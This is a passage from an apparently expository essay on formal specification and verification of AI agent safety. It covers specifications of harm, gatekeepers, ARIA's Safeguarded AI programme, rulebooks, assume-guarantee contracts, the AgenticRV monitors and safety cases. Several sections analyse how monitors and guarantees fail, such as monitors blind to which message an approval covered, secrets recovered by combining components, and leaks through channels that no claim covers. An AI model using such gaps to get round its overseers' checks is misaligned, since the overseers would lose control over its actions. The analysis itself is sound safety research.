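|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen | DNA sequences, hosts, means of spread | The machine makes no sequence on this list | Dangerous sequences that are not on the list |
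| A software exploit | Inputs, memory, access rights | No input makes the program write outside its own memory | An intruder with a stolen password |
| A manipulated voter | Messages, beliefs, what the voter would otherwise have believed | Every political message names its sender | True statements arranged to mislead |

A single logic could contain predicates for all three threats, but experts in each field would still have to define them. A biologist who can say which sequences are dangerous has no special knowledge of memory errors. The evidence also differs. A program can check the memory rule by analysing code, but nobody can observe what a voter would have believed without the messages.

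Dalrymple and colleagues agree that the right specification depends on the domain, and their examples vary in how close they are to being formal. For AI that translates computer code, they require the new program to be equivalent to the old one, which is close to a formal definition. For household robots, their specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which is still in ordinary language. Formalising it would bring back the difficulties of defining harm.

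### Harm that depends on context or on earlier steps

A constraint that checks only a message's text can't take into account who receives it. For example, an agent might send the message "Mrs Lee is at home alone on Friday from six" to her care service so that a nurse visits, or to a burglar, which would put her in danger. The constraint must either allow both messages or block both. Adding the recipient to the rule solves this case, but the log doesn't include people's intentions. If one in 1,000 requests for such information is malicious and nothing in the log distinguishes it from the others, a rule must either allow one harmful message or block 999 useful ones.

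The order and combination of actions matter too. Suppose the agent sends a supplier a list that pairs customer numbers with medical needs, and a week later a list that pairs customer numbers with names. The supplier can't tell from either list alone who has which condition, but can from both together. In a month with 200 external emails, a monitor would have to check 19,900 pairs to compare every two emails, and about 1.3 million triples to compare every three. Keeping a running record of what each recipient has learned and checking each new email against it takes much less computation, but this fails if the two lists go to two suppliers who share them.

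Rules about data flow can also catch such combinations. Each piece of data carries a label, such as "medical", and anything derived from it inherits the label. Language models make this difficult. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* explains that whatever a tool returns goes into the model's context and can influence everything the model does afterwards. If every later message inherits every label, the rule soon holds back all outgoing mail. Researchers are working on ways to pass labels on more selectively. The paper notes that most research on data flow in agents focuses on instructions that attackers hide in documents, so harm that builds up over ordinary work has received less attention.

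### Rules that conflict and people who disagree

Each new rule that closes a gap can also conflict with an existing rule. Xie and colleagues looked for such conflicts in the Model Spec. They call two rules inconsistent if the rules have the same authority and both apply in some possible situation where no response satisfies both, even after taking the document's examples and exceptions into account.

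In one conflict they found, a user asks the assistant to add comments to some code and return only the code, but the code contains a syntax error. One rule requires the assistant to leave everything else in the text unchanged, and another requires code to run without syntax errors, so the assistant can't obey both.

Checking every pair of the 405 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec would take 81,810 comparisons. Xie and colleagues instead had a language model examine 32 groups of related rules. It reported 13 possible conflicts, and they confirmed five. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began internal discussions. The search compared only rules with equal authority, because higher-ranked rules in the Model Spec override lower ones. Formal specifications can also use priorities. The five confirmed conflicts are a minimum, because the language model may have missed others.

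*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or leave a case open, much of the decision is left to the people who label training examples and to the training algorithm. The company's values then depend partly on unstated choices that its managers never saw.

Some conflicts remain because people want different things. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios include a request for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. One reader sees legitimate fiction and another sees an advertisement for theft, and more detail about the story would not necessarily lead them to agree. Even when an assistant has only one person to please, it is not obvious what it should serve. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values.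 If a customer tells the assistant to cancel her health insurance, following her instruction may well be against her interests.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally determine which risks are acceptable. A vote may not produce a consistent answer, though. Suppose the agent notices that a customer has missed several payments. It could say nothing, write to the customer, or call the adviser named in the file. Three groups of equal size rank the options as follows:

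- Staff: say nothing, write, call.
- Customers: write, call, say nothing.
- Regulators: call, say nothing, write.

Two groups out of three prefer saying nothing to writing, two prefer writing to calling, and two prefer calling to saying nothing. Whichever option the company chooses, a majority would prefer a different one. Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. A specification can require one of the three options, but what people want doesn't determine which one.

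### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that these difficulties are not just practical, and that nobody can ever specify harm completely. The argument uses information theory. Pick a case at random, and let $O$ be the true answer to "is this harmful?" and $X$ the specification's answer. The *entropy* $H(O)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the true answer is before anyone consults the specification. $H(O\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the specification reveals about harm:

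$$I(O;X)=H(O)-H(O\mid X).$$

Young's theorem states that if harm is external to the specification, then

$$I(O;X)<H(O).$$

In the proof sketch, $O$ is external, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would need $I(O;X)=H(O)$ and so would fully determine $O$. This contradicts the first claim, so the inequality must be strict.

The conclusion depends on what "external" means. If it means only that harm exists independently of the specification, the first step is wrong. For example, when somebody tosses a coin in another room and sends an accurate report, the toss is external to the report, but the report contains all the information about it, so the mutual information equals the toss's entropy of one bit. If "external" means that harm contains information missing from the specification, the theorem is true but only restates its premise. By the formula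 above, $I(O;X)<H(O)$ means exactly that some uncertainty remains.

In a later paper, Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, describes the result as a direct consequence of the *data processing inequality*, which says that no calculation can add information to its input. That inequality doesn't rule out equality, so it can't prove the theorem alone. It does support a weaker result. Let $Z$ be everything that the specification's predicates can observe about a case. Because the specification computes $X$ from $Z$,

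$$I(O;X)\le I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z).$$

If the record leaves any doubt about harm, $H(O\mid Z)$ is positive and no rule based on that record can be complete. The message about Mrs Lee has this problem, because identical records can lead to a nurse's visit or a burglary. This limit isn't specific to harm, and better records reduce it.

Young's argument also relies on disagreement. In the main example, a hospital's system must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, and people disagree about which choice minimises harm. If the true answer depends on whom one asks, a specification must name a judge to determine it. The hospital can name one, but other people may reject that judge's answers, so the dispute seems to be more about authority than about a lack of information.

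Entropy is also a poor measure of such disagreement. Young suggests estimating $H(O)$ from how much people disagree about labels, and gives 0.8 bits as an example of high disagreement. But if everybody agrees about every case and a quarter of the cases are harmful, $H(O)$ is

$$-0.25\log_2 0.25-0.75\log_2 0.75\approx0.81.$$

A specification could capture all of it by copying the labels that everybody agrees on.

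Even if a specification of harm must be incomplete, a system that obeys it can still be safe. Young proposes the ratio $I(O;X)/H(O)$ as a measure of safety, with 1 as the unattainable ideal, but the ratio doesn't measure whether a rule forbids the harmful cases, which is what a company needs. A rule that holds every external email for approval gives the same verdict on every message, so nobody can tell from the verdict which messages contain customer data, and the ratio is 0. The rule still stops every unapproved leak by email. A rule that releases exactly the harmful messages and blocks all the others has a ratio of 1, because a reader can tell from each verdict whether the message is harmful.

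Young is probably right that nobody will write a complete definition of harm, but the unlisted threats, missing context and disagreements support that conclusion better than the theorem does. Young also says that a counterexample can refute a single rule but not a whole specification, unless people already have a complete account of harm. If a robot obeys every rule but causes psychological harm, its makers can reply that psychological harm wasn't on their list. They can still claim that the robot complied with the specification, but one case that everybody recognises as harmful refutes the claim that the specification covers all harm.

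*The Specification Trap* (2025) instead attributes the weakness to keeping a specification fixed. It doesn't claim that specifications are useless or that nobody can represent values formally. Regular revision would help with threats that appear over time, but people usually add a rule only after the threat has harmed someone.

Young proposes instead to limit what a machine can physically do, for example by capping a robot's speed and force in hardware that software can't override. Such a cap is still a specification, of the limited kind at level 3. It doesn't require a definition of harm, but it applies only to harm that needs speed or force.

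### The dispute over formal verification

Critics of guaranteed safe AI say it can deliver only such narrow limits. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal methods as one part of AI safety but thinks advocates claim too much. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

Advocates reply, with good reason, that they would verify each action the AI proposes, not its parameters. A *gatekeeper* sits between the AI and the world. The AI must submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper checks the proof, much as the office's mail gateway checks each email for an approval.

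Hatfield-Dodds's second, harder to answer objection is that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have people work directly on which threats they fear and why those threats would or wouldn't materialise. Other critics point to the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers formally verified properties of its software, but their proof didn't cover the landing. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of that risk.

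Defenders answer that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only puts an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature may be right even if it can't predict the temperature, and that limit may be all a proof needs. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a simpler backup when they diverge. This approach works for a power grid, where engineers know which quantities matter, but it is much less convincing for a voter's beliefs, where a bound wide enough to be trustworthy would probably be too wide to prove anything.

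Hatfield-Dodds understood the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to propose that machines that make DNA should prove that each sequence is safe for humans, and said such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Another critic noted that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

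The reply is that nobody needs to simulate a body. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. If $L$ is a list of forbidden sequences, the rule is

$$\forall s\;\big(\mathit{make}(s)\rightarrow s\notin L\big).$$

Advocates have also described a stricter version, in which a biosafety board approves a list $W$ and the machine makes nothing else:

$$\forall s\;\big(\mathit{make}(s)\rightarrow s\in W\big).$$

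A verifier can check either rule without knowing any biology. If nobody has considered a sequence, the first rule lets the machine make it and the second does not. The second rule therefore protects against unlisted threats, provided that the board makes no mistakes, but a laboratory that wants a harmless new sequence has to wait for approval.

One defender suggests a rule that would require less waiting. A program would check whether a virus's proteins could help it enter human cells, and refuse any sequence for which it couldn't rule this out. The defender admits that the rule would block some useful gene therapies. The rule would also miss other kinds of threats, such as toxins, which can harm people without infecting them.

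Hatfield-Dodds's third objection concerns proposals to build AI tools that only produce verified answers, instead of agents that act. Somebody can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out each answer. Some advocates would require a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which limits its influence to at most one bit per question. But the requirement restrains only people who keep the check in place, and few requests in an office have a single correct answer.

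The two sides disagree less than the titles of their talks and papers suggest. Defenders accept that conversation is too open for a formal specification of safety, and recommend the approach for power grids, supply chains and critical software. Critics accept that verified software is worth having. Their remaining objection is that defenders cite the dangers of powerful general AI to argue that proofs are necessary, but cite closed domains to argue that proofs are feasible. That objection seems fair, because proofs about closed domains don't add up to a proof about a general-purpose system.

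The value of the narrow proofs depends on whether a threat has to pass through a point that somebody can guard. Customer data sent by email has to pass through the email gateway, and anyone who wants to make DNA needs a synthesis machine. A campaign to manipulate voters can use any website, phone call or conversation, so there is no comparable place for a gatekeeper. Even where a gatekeeper is possible, the proof applies to a design, and an inspector has to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches it. The proof also doesn't protect against someone who buys a machine without a gatekeeper.

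## One language for many domains, and ways to combine specifications

Biologists and network engineers need different rules, but they could write them in the same language. Hospitals and shipping companies both use SQL, the standard language for databases, without having to agree on what a patient or a container is. Similarly, people using a common specification language would still have to define harm themselves. The main benefit of such a language would be to let people connect models from different fields. For example, a proof about a power grid may need a model of an epidemic, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity.

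### ARIA's common language

The lockdown example comes from the 2024 thesis of Safeguarded AI, a research programme that is probably the largest attempt to build such a language. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, has backed the programme with £59 million. David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, wrote the thesis as the programme's first director.

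Dalrymple proposes a framework in which experts, with help from AI, can define whatever their field needs, because a list of the kinds of things in the world would never be complete. The framework has to cover very different kinds of systems, even within the office. The approval queue is discrete, because it holds a whole number of requests. The temperature of the server room is continuous, the filter's misses are random, and the recipients' behaviour is uncertain in Knight's sense, since nobody can justify a probability for it. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) judges that existing languages for simulating physical systems, such as Modelica, can't adequately express probabilistic models of the real world, let alone proofs about them.

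In the new language, people would state constraints as probabilistic temporal claims, like C4, and as counterfactual queries, like C5. One formula could combine the two. Let $D_a=1$ if a customer ends up in financial difficulty given the agent's actual behaviour, and $D_0=1$ if the same customer would have done so had the agent done nothing. The company could then require

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\;P_M\big(D_a=1\wedge D_0=0\big)\le 0.0001.$$

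In every model $M$ that the company considers possible, there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the customer is in difficulty but would have avoided it without the agent. PCTL can express a limit on a probability but not the comparison with inaction.

### Why category theory

Category theory is a branch of mathematics about how things of any kind connect. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for joining two arrows when one ends where the other begins. Ammann, who now directs the programme, points out that electronic circuits, Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between places) and many other engineering notations are all diagrams of related objects, so one framework can describe them all. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, adds the more practical reason that software based on general, abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. Baez,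 a mathematician, chose not to take part in the programme, though it uses his work.

In the office, one arrow could lead from a task to a draft, and another from the draft to what leaves the company. If an engineer knows only which steps are possible, a task $x$ can lead to an outcome $z$ when some draft $y$ connects them:

$$\mathrm{can}(x,z)=\bigvee_y\big(\mathrm{can}_1(x,y)\wedge\mathrm{can}_2(y,z)\big).$$

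If the engineer knows the probabilities, the rule is

$$P(x,z)=\sum_y P_1(x,y)\,P_2(y,z).$$

With the earlier figures, the agent drafts a leaking message with probability 0.02 and the filter misses it with probability 0.004, so the chance of a leak is 0.00008. The two rules have the same shape, with multiplication in place of "and" and addition in place of "or". For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. If a property follows from the shape alone, researchers have to prove it only once. For example, a chain of three components gives the same result whichever two an engineer joins first.

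A common language can't supply missing information, though. If the filter's supplier states only that misses are possible, the chance of a leak could be anything from 0 to 0.02, and the company can't establish C4.

At ARIA's meeting in March 2024, researchers moved towards a consensus that systems and specifications belong in two separate mathematical structures, linked by proofs. In the simplest case, a system is the set of runs it can produce, a specification is the set of runs it allows, and a proof shows that the first set lies inside the second. Matteo Capucci, one of the programme's researchers, commented under Baez's post that much of the work is combining existing methods, and that the innovation is mostly in doing it all at once.

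### Tools and definitions so far

ARIA compares its aim to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model of data, which led to SQL. Commercial SQL databases took about nine years to appear. Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and ends in 2027, so it has much less time.

The Topos Institute's CatColab, a program for building models collaboratively, is already available. Since the June 2026 release, users can join models in any of its modelling languages by sharing variables, according to *CatColab v0.6* (Topos Institute, 2026). For example, a model of staff workload and a model of customer complaints could share the number of unanswered emails. CatColab covers the modelling part of ARIA's plan, but not the proofs.

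*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) describes the main published theory, a framework for building systems from parts. The full definition of the languages is meant to be a single document. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth, Baez reported that a small group was to write its 300 pages by September 2026. He also reported that the programme had cut all but a few theory teams off from the main project and left them free to pursue their own work. He wrote as an outsider and apologised for any errors. ARIA's list of theory projects had 22 entries in August 2026, of which 15 were still active.

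The planned software includes a shared store of models, specifications and proofs. If two teams make incompatible changes, the store should identify the constraint that combining them would violate, not just the conflicting lines of text. This would help the company notice that a new rule conflicts with C1 before anyone deploys it, provided both rules are in the store.

### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

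Dalrymple's original aim, in 2024, went beyond a toolkit to using frontier AI to build gatekeepers that would check what other powerful AI systems do. He hoped a convincing demonstration would make it rational for governments and companies to agree to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. On his assumptions, this required a research path that would take less than 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI.

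ARIA (2025) planned to give one organisation £18 million for the machine learning this needed. In November 2025 it cancelled that part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team. ARIA moved the £18 million to the toolkit.

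ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids. According to the programme's website, one reason was that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and his successor, Ammann, published a new thesis in May 2026. It makes cybersecurity the first application and acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

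Formal verification has already had a success in cybersecurity. In HACMS, an American military research programme, formally verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In ARIA's rolling call for proposals, teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each result.

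The choice seems sensible, but it is a weak test of the common language. Security software is mostly discrete, and existing tools can already express many of its rules. A verified firewall could succeed without connecting models from different domains, such as an epidemic and a power grid.

### Ranking the rules

Companies don't have to wait for a common language before they combine specifications. One method, which Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars in 2019, is a *rulebook*, a set of rules with a ranking that may be incomplete. Each rule $r$ gives every possible course of action $x$ a score $r(x)$ for how badly $x$ breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. Then $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

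$$\forall r\;\Big(r(x)>r(y)\;\rightarrow\;\exists r'\text{ ranked above }r:\;r'(x)<r'(y)\Big).$$

In words, wherever $x$ does worse than $y$, it must do better on some higher-ranked rule.

Suppose the company learns one evening that 300 heaters it sold can catch fire. A safety rule requires a warning to their owners within an hour, but the approver has gone home. The agent can identify the 300 owners only from customer records, and a warning that quotes a customer's serial number contains customer data. A lower-ranked rule forbids alarming people needlessly. The agent has three options:

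| Option | Owners not warned in time | Unapproved emails with customer data (C1) | People alarmed needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the approver | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Send each owner a warning with the serial number | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Send all 5,000 heater customers a general warning | 0 | 0 | 4,700 |

The general warning is best, however the company ranks the safety rule against C1. It breaks only the lowest rule, and it beats each alternative on a higher one. (This assumes that a customer's own email address doesn't count as customer data in a message to that customer.)

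Now suppose a general warning would be useless because customers can't find the serial number themselves. If the safety rule ranks above C1, the agent should send the 300 emails, and if C1 ranks higher, it should wait. If the company hasn't ranked the two, neither option is at least as good as the other, and a person has to decide.

The ranking resolves the conflict, but C1 is no longer absolute. A ranking also doesn't specify how much of one goal can be traded for another, so if the safety rule comes first, warning one more owner in time justifies any number of leaks. An outsider who wants customer data now has a reason to fake a product recall, so the predicate "this product is dangerous" must also withstand attack.

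Violations also get harder to detect, because one trace can show that the agent sent an unapproved email but not whether it had a better option. To show that the agent broke the rulebook, someone has to establish which other actions were available and how they would have turned out.

### Contracts between components

ContrAgent's contracts pair an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about the agent. Engineers can also write such a contract for each component and combine the contracts, a method called *assume-guarantee* reasoning. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives the form many of its proofs would take: if condition $A$ holds for a part of the system at one time, then the probability that condition $B$ holds at a later time is within a certain range.

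Suppose that after an ordinary request ($A$), the agent and filter leave no customer data unflagged ($B$) with probability at least $1-\delta_1$. Suppose also that whenever $B$ holds, the gateway prevents a leak ($C$) with probability at least $1-\delta_2$. Then

$$P(C\mid A)\ge(1-\delta_1)(1-\delta_2).$$

The earlier model gives $\delta_1=0.00008$, and a perfect proof for the gateway would give $\delta_2=0$. With these values, the chance of a leak is at most 0.00008 and C4 holds.

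The guarantee and the assumption have to match exactly. If the agent tries again after a hold, the gateway needs the figure for $B$ to cover every draft. If the figure covers only the first draft of each task, each component can meet its own contract while the whole system breaks C4. The same problem arises if the filter's supplier and the gateway's engineers define "customer data" differently.

Components often rely on each other. The gateway sends only approved messages if the queue's records have been genuine so far, and the queue's records are genuine if the gateway has sent only valid requests so far. This apparently circular reasoning works for safety properties because, if something went wrong, there would be a first failure. The component responsible would have failed while its assumption still held, which its contract rules out.

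The argument fails for liveness properties. Suppose the agent guarantees that it will eventually revise a draft if the approver eventually comments, and the approver guarantees that it will eventually comment if the agent eventually revises. If both wait forever, neither breaks its contract, and there is no first failure.

Secrecy can also fail when components are combined. Suppose one component adds a random eight-digit number to a customer's account number, keeps the last eight digits of the sum and emails them to a supplier. The email looks equally random for every customer, so the component's external mail satisfies the probabilistic version of C2. But the component also passes the random number to a second component, which never reads a customer record and forwards whatever it receives to the same supplier. The supplier can then subtract one number from the other and recover the account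 number. To prevent this, the first component's contract would also have to cover its internal messages.

*A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning* (Myers, 2025) studies the general algebra of combining guarantees about connected systems. ARIA's new thesis lists a 2026 preprint by Capucci and Myers on the same subject. Such work can show when proofs about the parts combine into a proof about the whole, but someone still has to check each assumption about the outside world, such as the assumption that the approver reads the messages.

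### Monitors that use different languages

The company could run several monitors and combine their verdicts instead of translating all its rules into one language. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a system that works this way. It records each event in a common format, gives each monitor only the parts it needs, and translates every verdict into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error". A policy then determines what happens to the tool call.

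Ferrando tested it on an agent workflow that repairs faults and sends reports. A temporal monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup point before any repair, and forbade reports labelled as secret. A second monitor, an ordinary program, checked each report's destination and searched its text for a particular secret string. Ferrando scripted seven sequences of actions, containing 6 unsafe and 28 safe requests, and ran them with each combination of monitors. In a second experiment, the approvals and reports passed through two software systems, and a report needed an approval for the same incident.

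| Experiment | Set-up | Unsafe requests that got through (of 6) | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No monitor | 6 | 0 of 28 |
| First | Temporal monitor alone | 2 | 0 of 28 |
| First | Content monitor alone | 2 | 0 of 28 |
| First | Both | 0 | 0 of 28 |
| Second | Both, with complete records for each incident | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Second | Both, without incident labels | 1 | 0 of 2 |
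| Second | Both, but the temporal monitor receives events from one system only | 0 | 2 of 2 |

The temporal monitor alone let through a report to an unapproved destination and a secret report with a wrong label. The content monitor alone let through repairs with a missing or outdated approval. The actions in these tests came from scripts that Ferrando wrote to contain these faults, not from a language model, so the results show that the monitors can work together but not how often they would prevent harm in practice. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Eight trivial monitors added less than a millisecond to a tool call, although real monitors would take longer.

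The second experiment shows what can get lost between the event record and the monitor. Without incident labels, an approval for one incident also released a report about another. Ferrando states the general condition: if two histories look the same to a monitor, the rule must give the same answer for both,

$$\mathrm{obs}(\tau)=\mathrm{obs}(\tau')\;\Rightarrow\;b(\tau)=b(\tau').$$

Here $\mathrm{obs}(\tau)$ is what the monitor receives from history $\tau$, and $b(\tau)$ is the correct answer. If the office's monitor detects an approval but not which message it was for, "approve A, send A" and "approve A, send B" look identical. C1 allows the first and forbids the second, so no monitor with only that information can give the correct answer for both.

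Removing events can also change what a rule means. The temporal monitor required an approval within its last six steps, where a step is one event the monitor receives. If the company stops sending some routine events, an old approval stays within those six steps for longer.

The common verdicts also lose detail. "Unsafe destination" and "secret content" both become "reject", although the agent could fix the first by choosing another recipient. AgenticRV keeps the original verdicts for later review, but the policy doesn't use them. Under a policy where any rejection blocks a call, C1's monitor stops the personal fire warnings regardless of what a safety monitor reports. AgenticRV can instead give some monitors priority, but someone has to rank them, as in a rulebook.

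### Claims with stated limits

Some evidence can't become a monitor's verdict, such as a privacy officer's judgement or a test of last month's mail. A *safety case* can combine it with proofs. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Some of the claims can be formal constraints, and each can state the conditions under which it holds. Part of the office's safety case might look like this:

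| Claim | Evidence | Holds only while |
|---|---|---|
| No flagged external email leaves without approval | Proof about the gateway | Nobody changes the gateway's code, and all outgoing mail passes through it |
| The filter misses at most 0.4% of messages with customer data | Test on a sample of drafts | Drafts resemble the sample, and the agent never tries again after a hold |
| Every approval request gets an answer within four hours | Staff rota and logs | An approver is on duty |
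| The agent causes no extra fees or missed payments | Randomised experiment | The model and the customers stay much the same |

The last claim is much narrower than C5, but the company has some chance of supporting it.

Such conditions can lapse even if nobody at the company does anything. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models from other companies, which may update them without notice, so an owner can't assume that the system it assessed is still the one running. They propose updating the safety case continuously with results from testing and monitoring. For the office, the claims about the filter and payments should at least be suspended when the model version changes, until someone has repeated the tests. The proof about the gateway can stand, because it doesn't depend on the model.

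If the claims come from different organisations, the company also needs evidence that the claims are about the system it uses. Ammann's thesis raises this problem for proofs. A regulator or customer who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

The overall conclusion covers only the tasks for which all four conditions in the table hold. If each condition holds for 90 per cent of tasks, all four may hold together for as few as 60 per cent. The company also can't calculate one level of confidence from a proof, a sample and a judgement without further assumptions. A person has to decide whether the three together show that the assistant is safe enough.

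Harm can also occur when every claim is true but none covers it. Suppose the filter's supplier makes claims only about emails, the gateway's engineers only about flagged messages, and the calendar's supplier only about delivering invitations to the right people. A leak through a calendar invitation then contradicts none of these claims. The company will notice the gap only if someone compares what the claims cover with a list of the ways customer data can leave.
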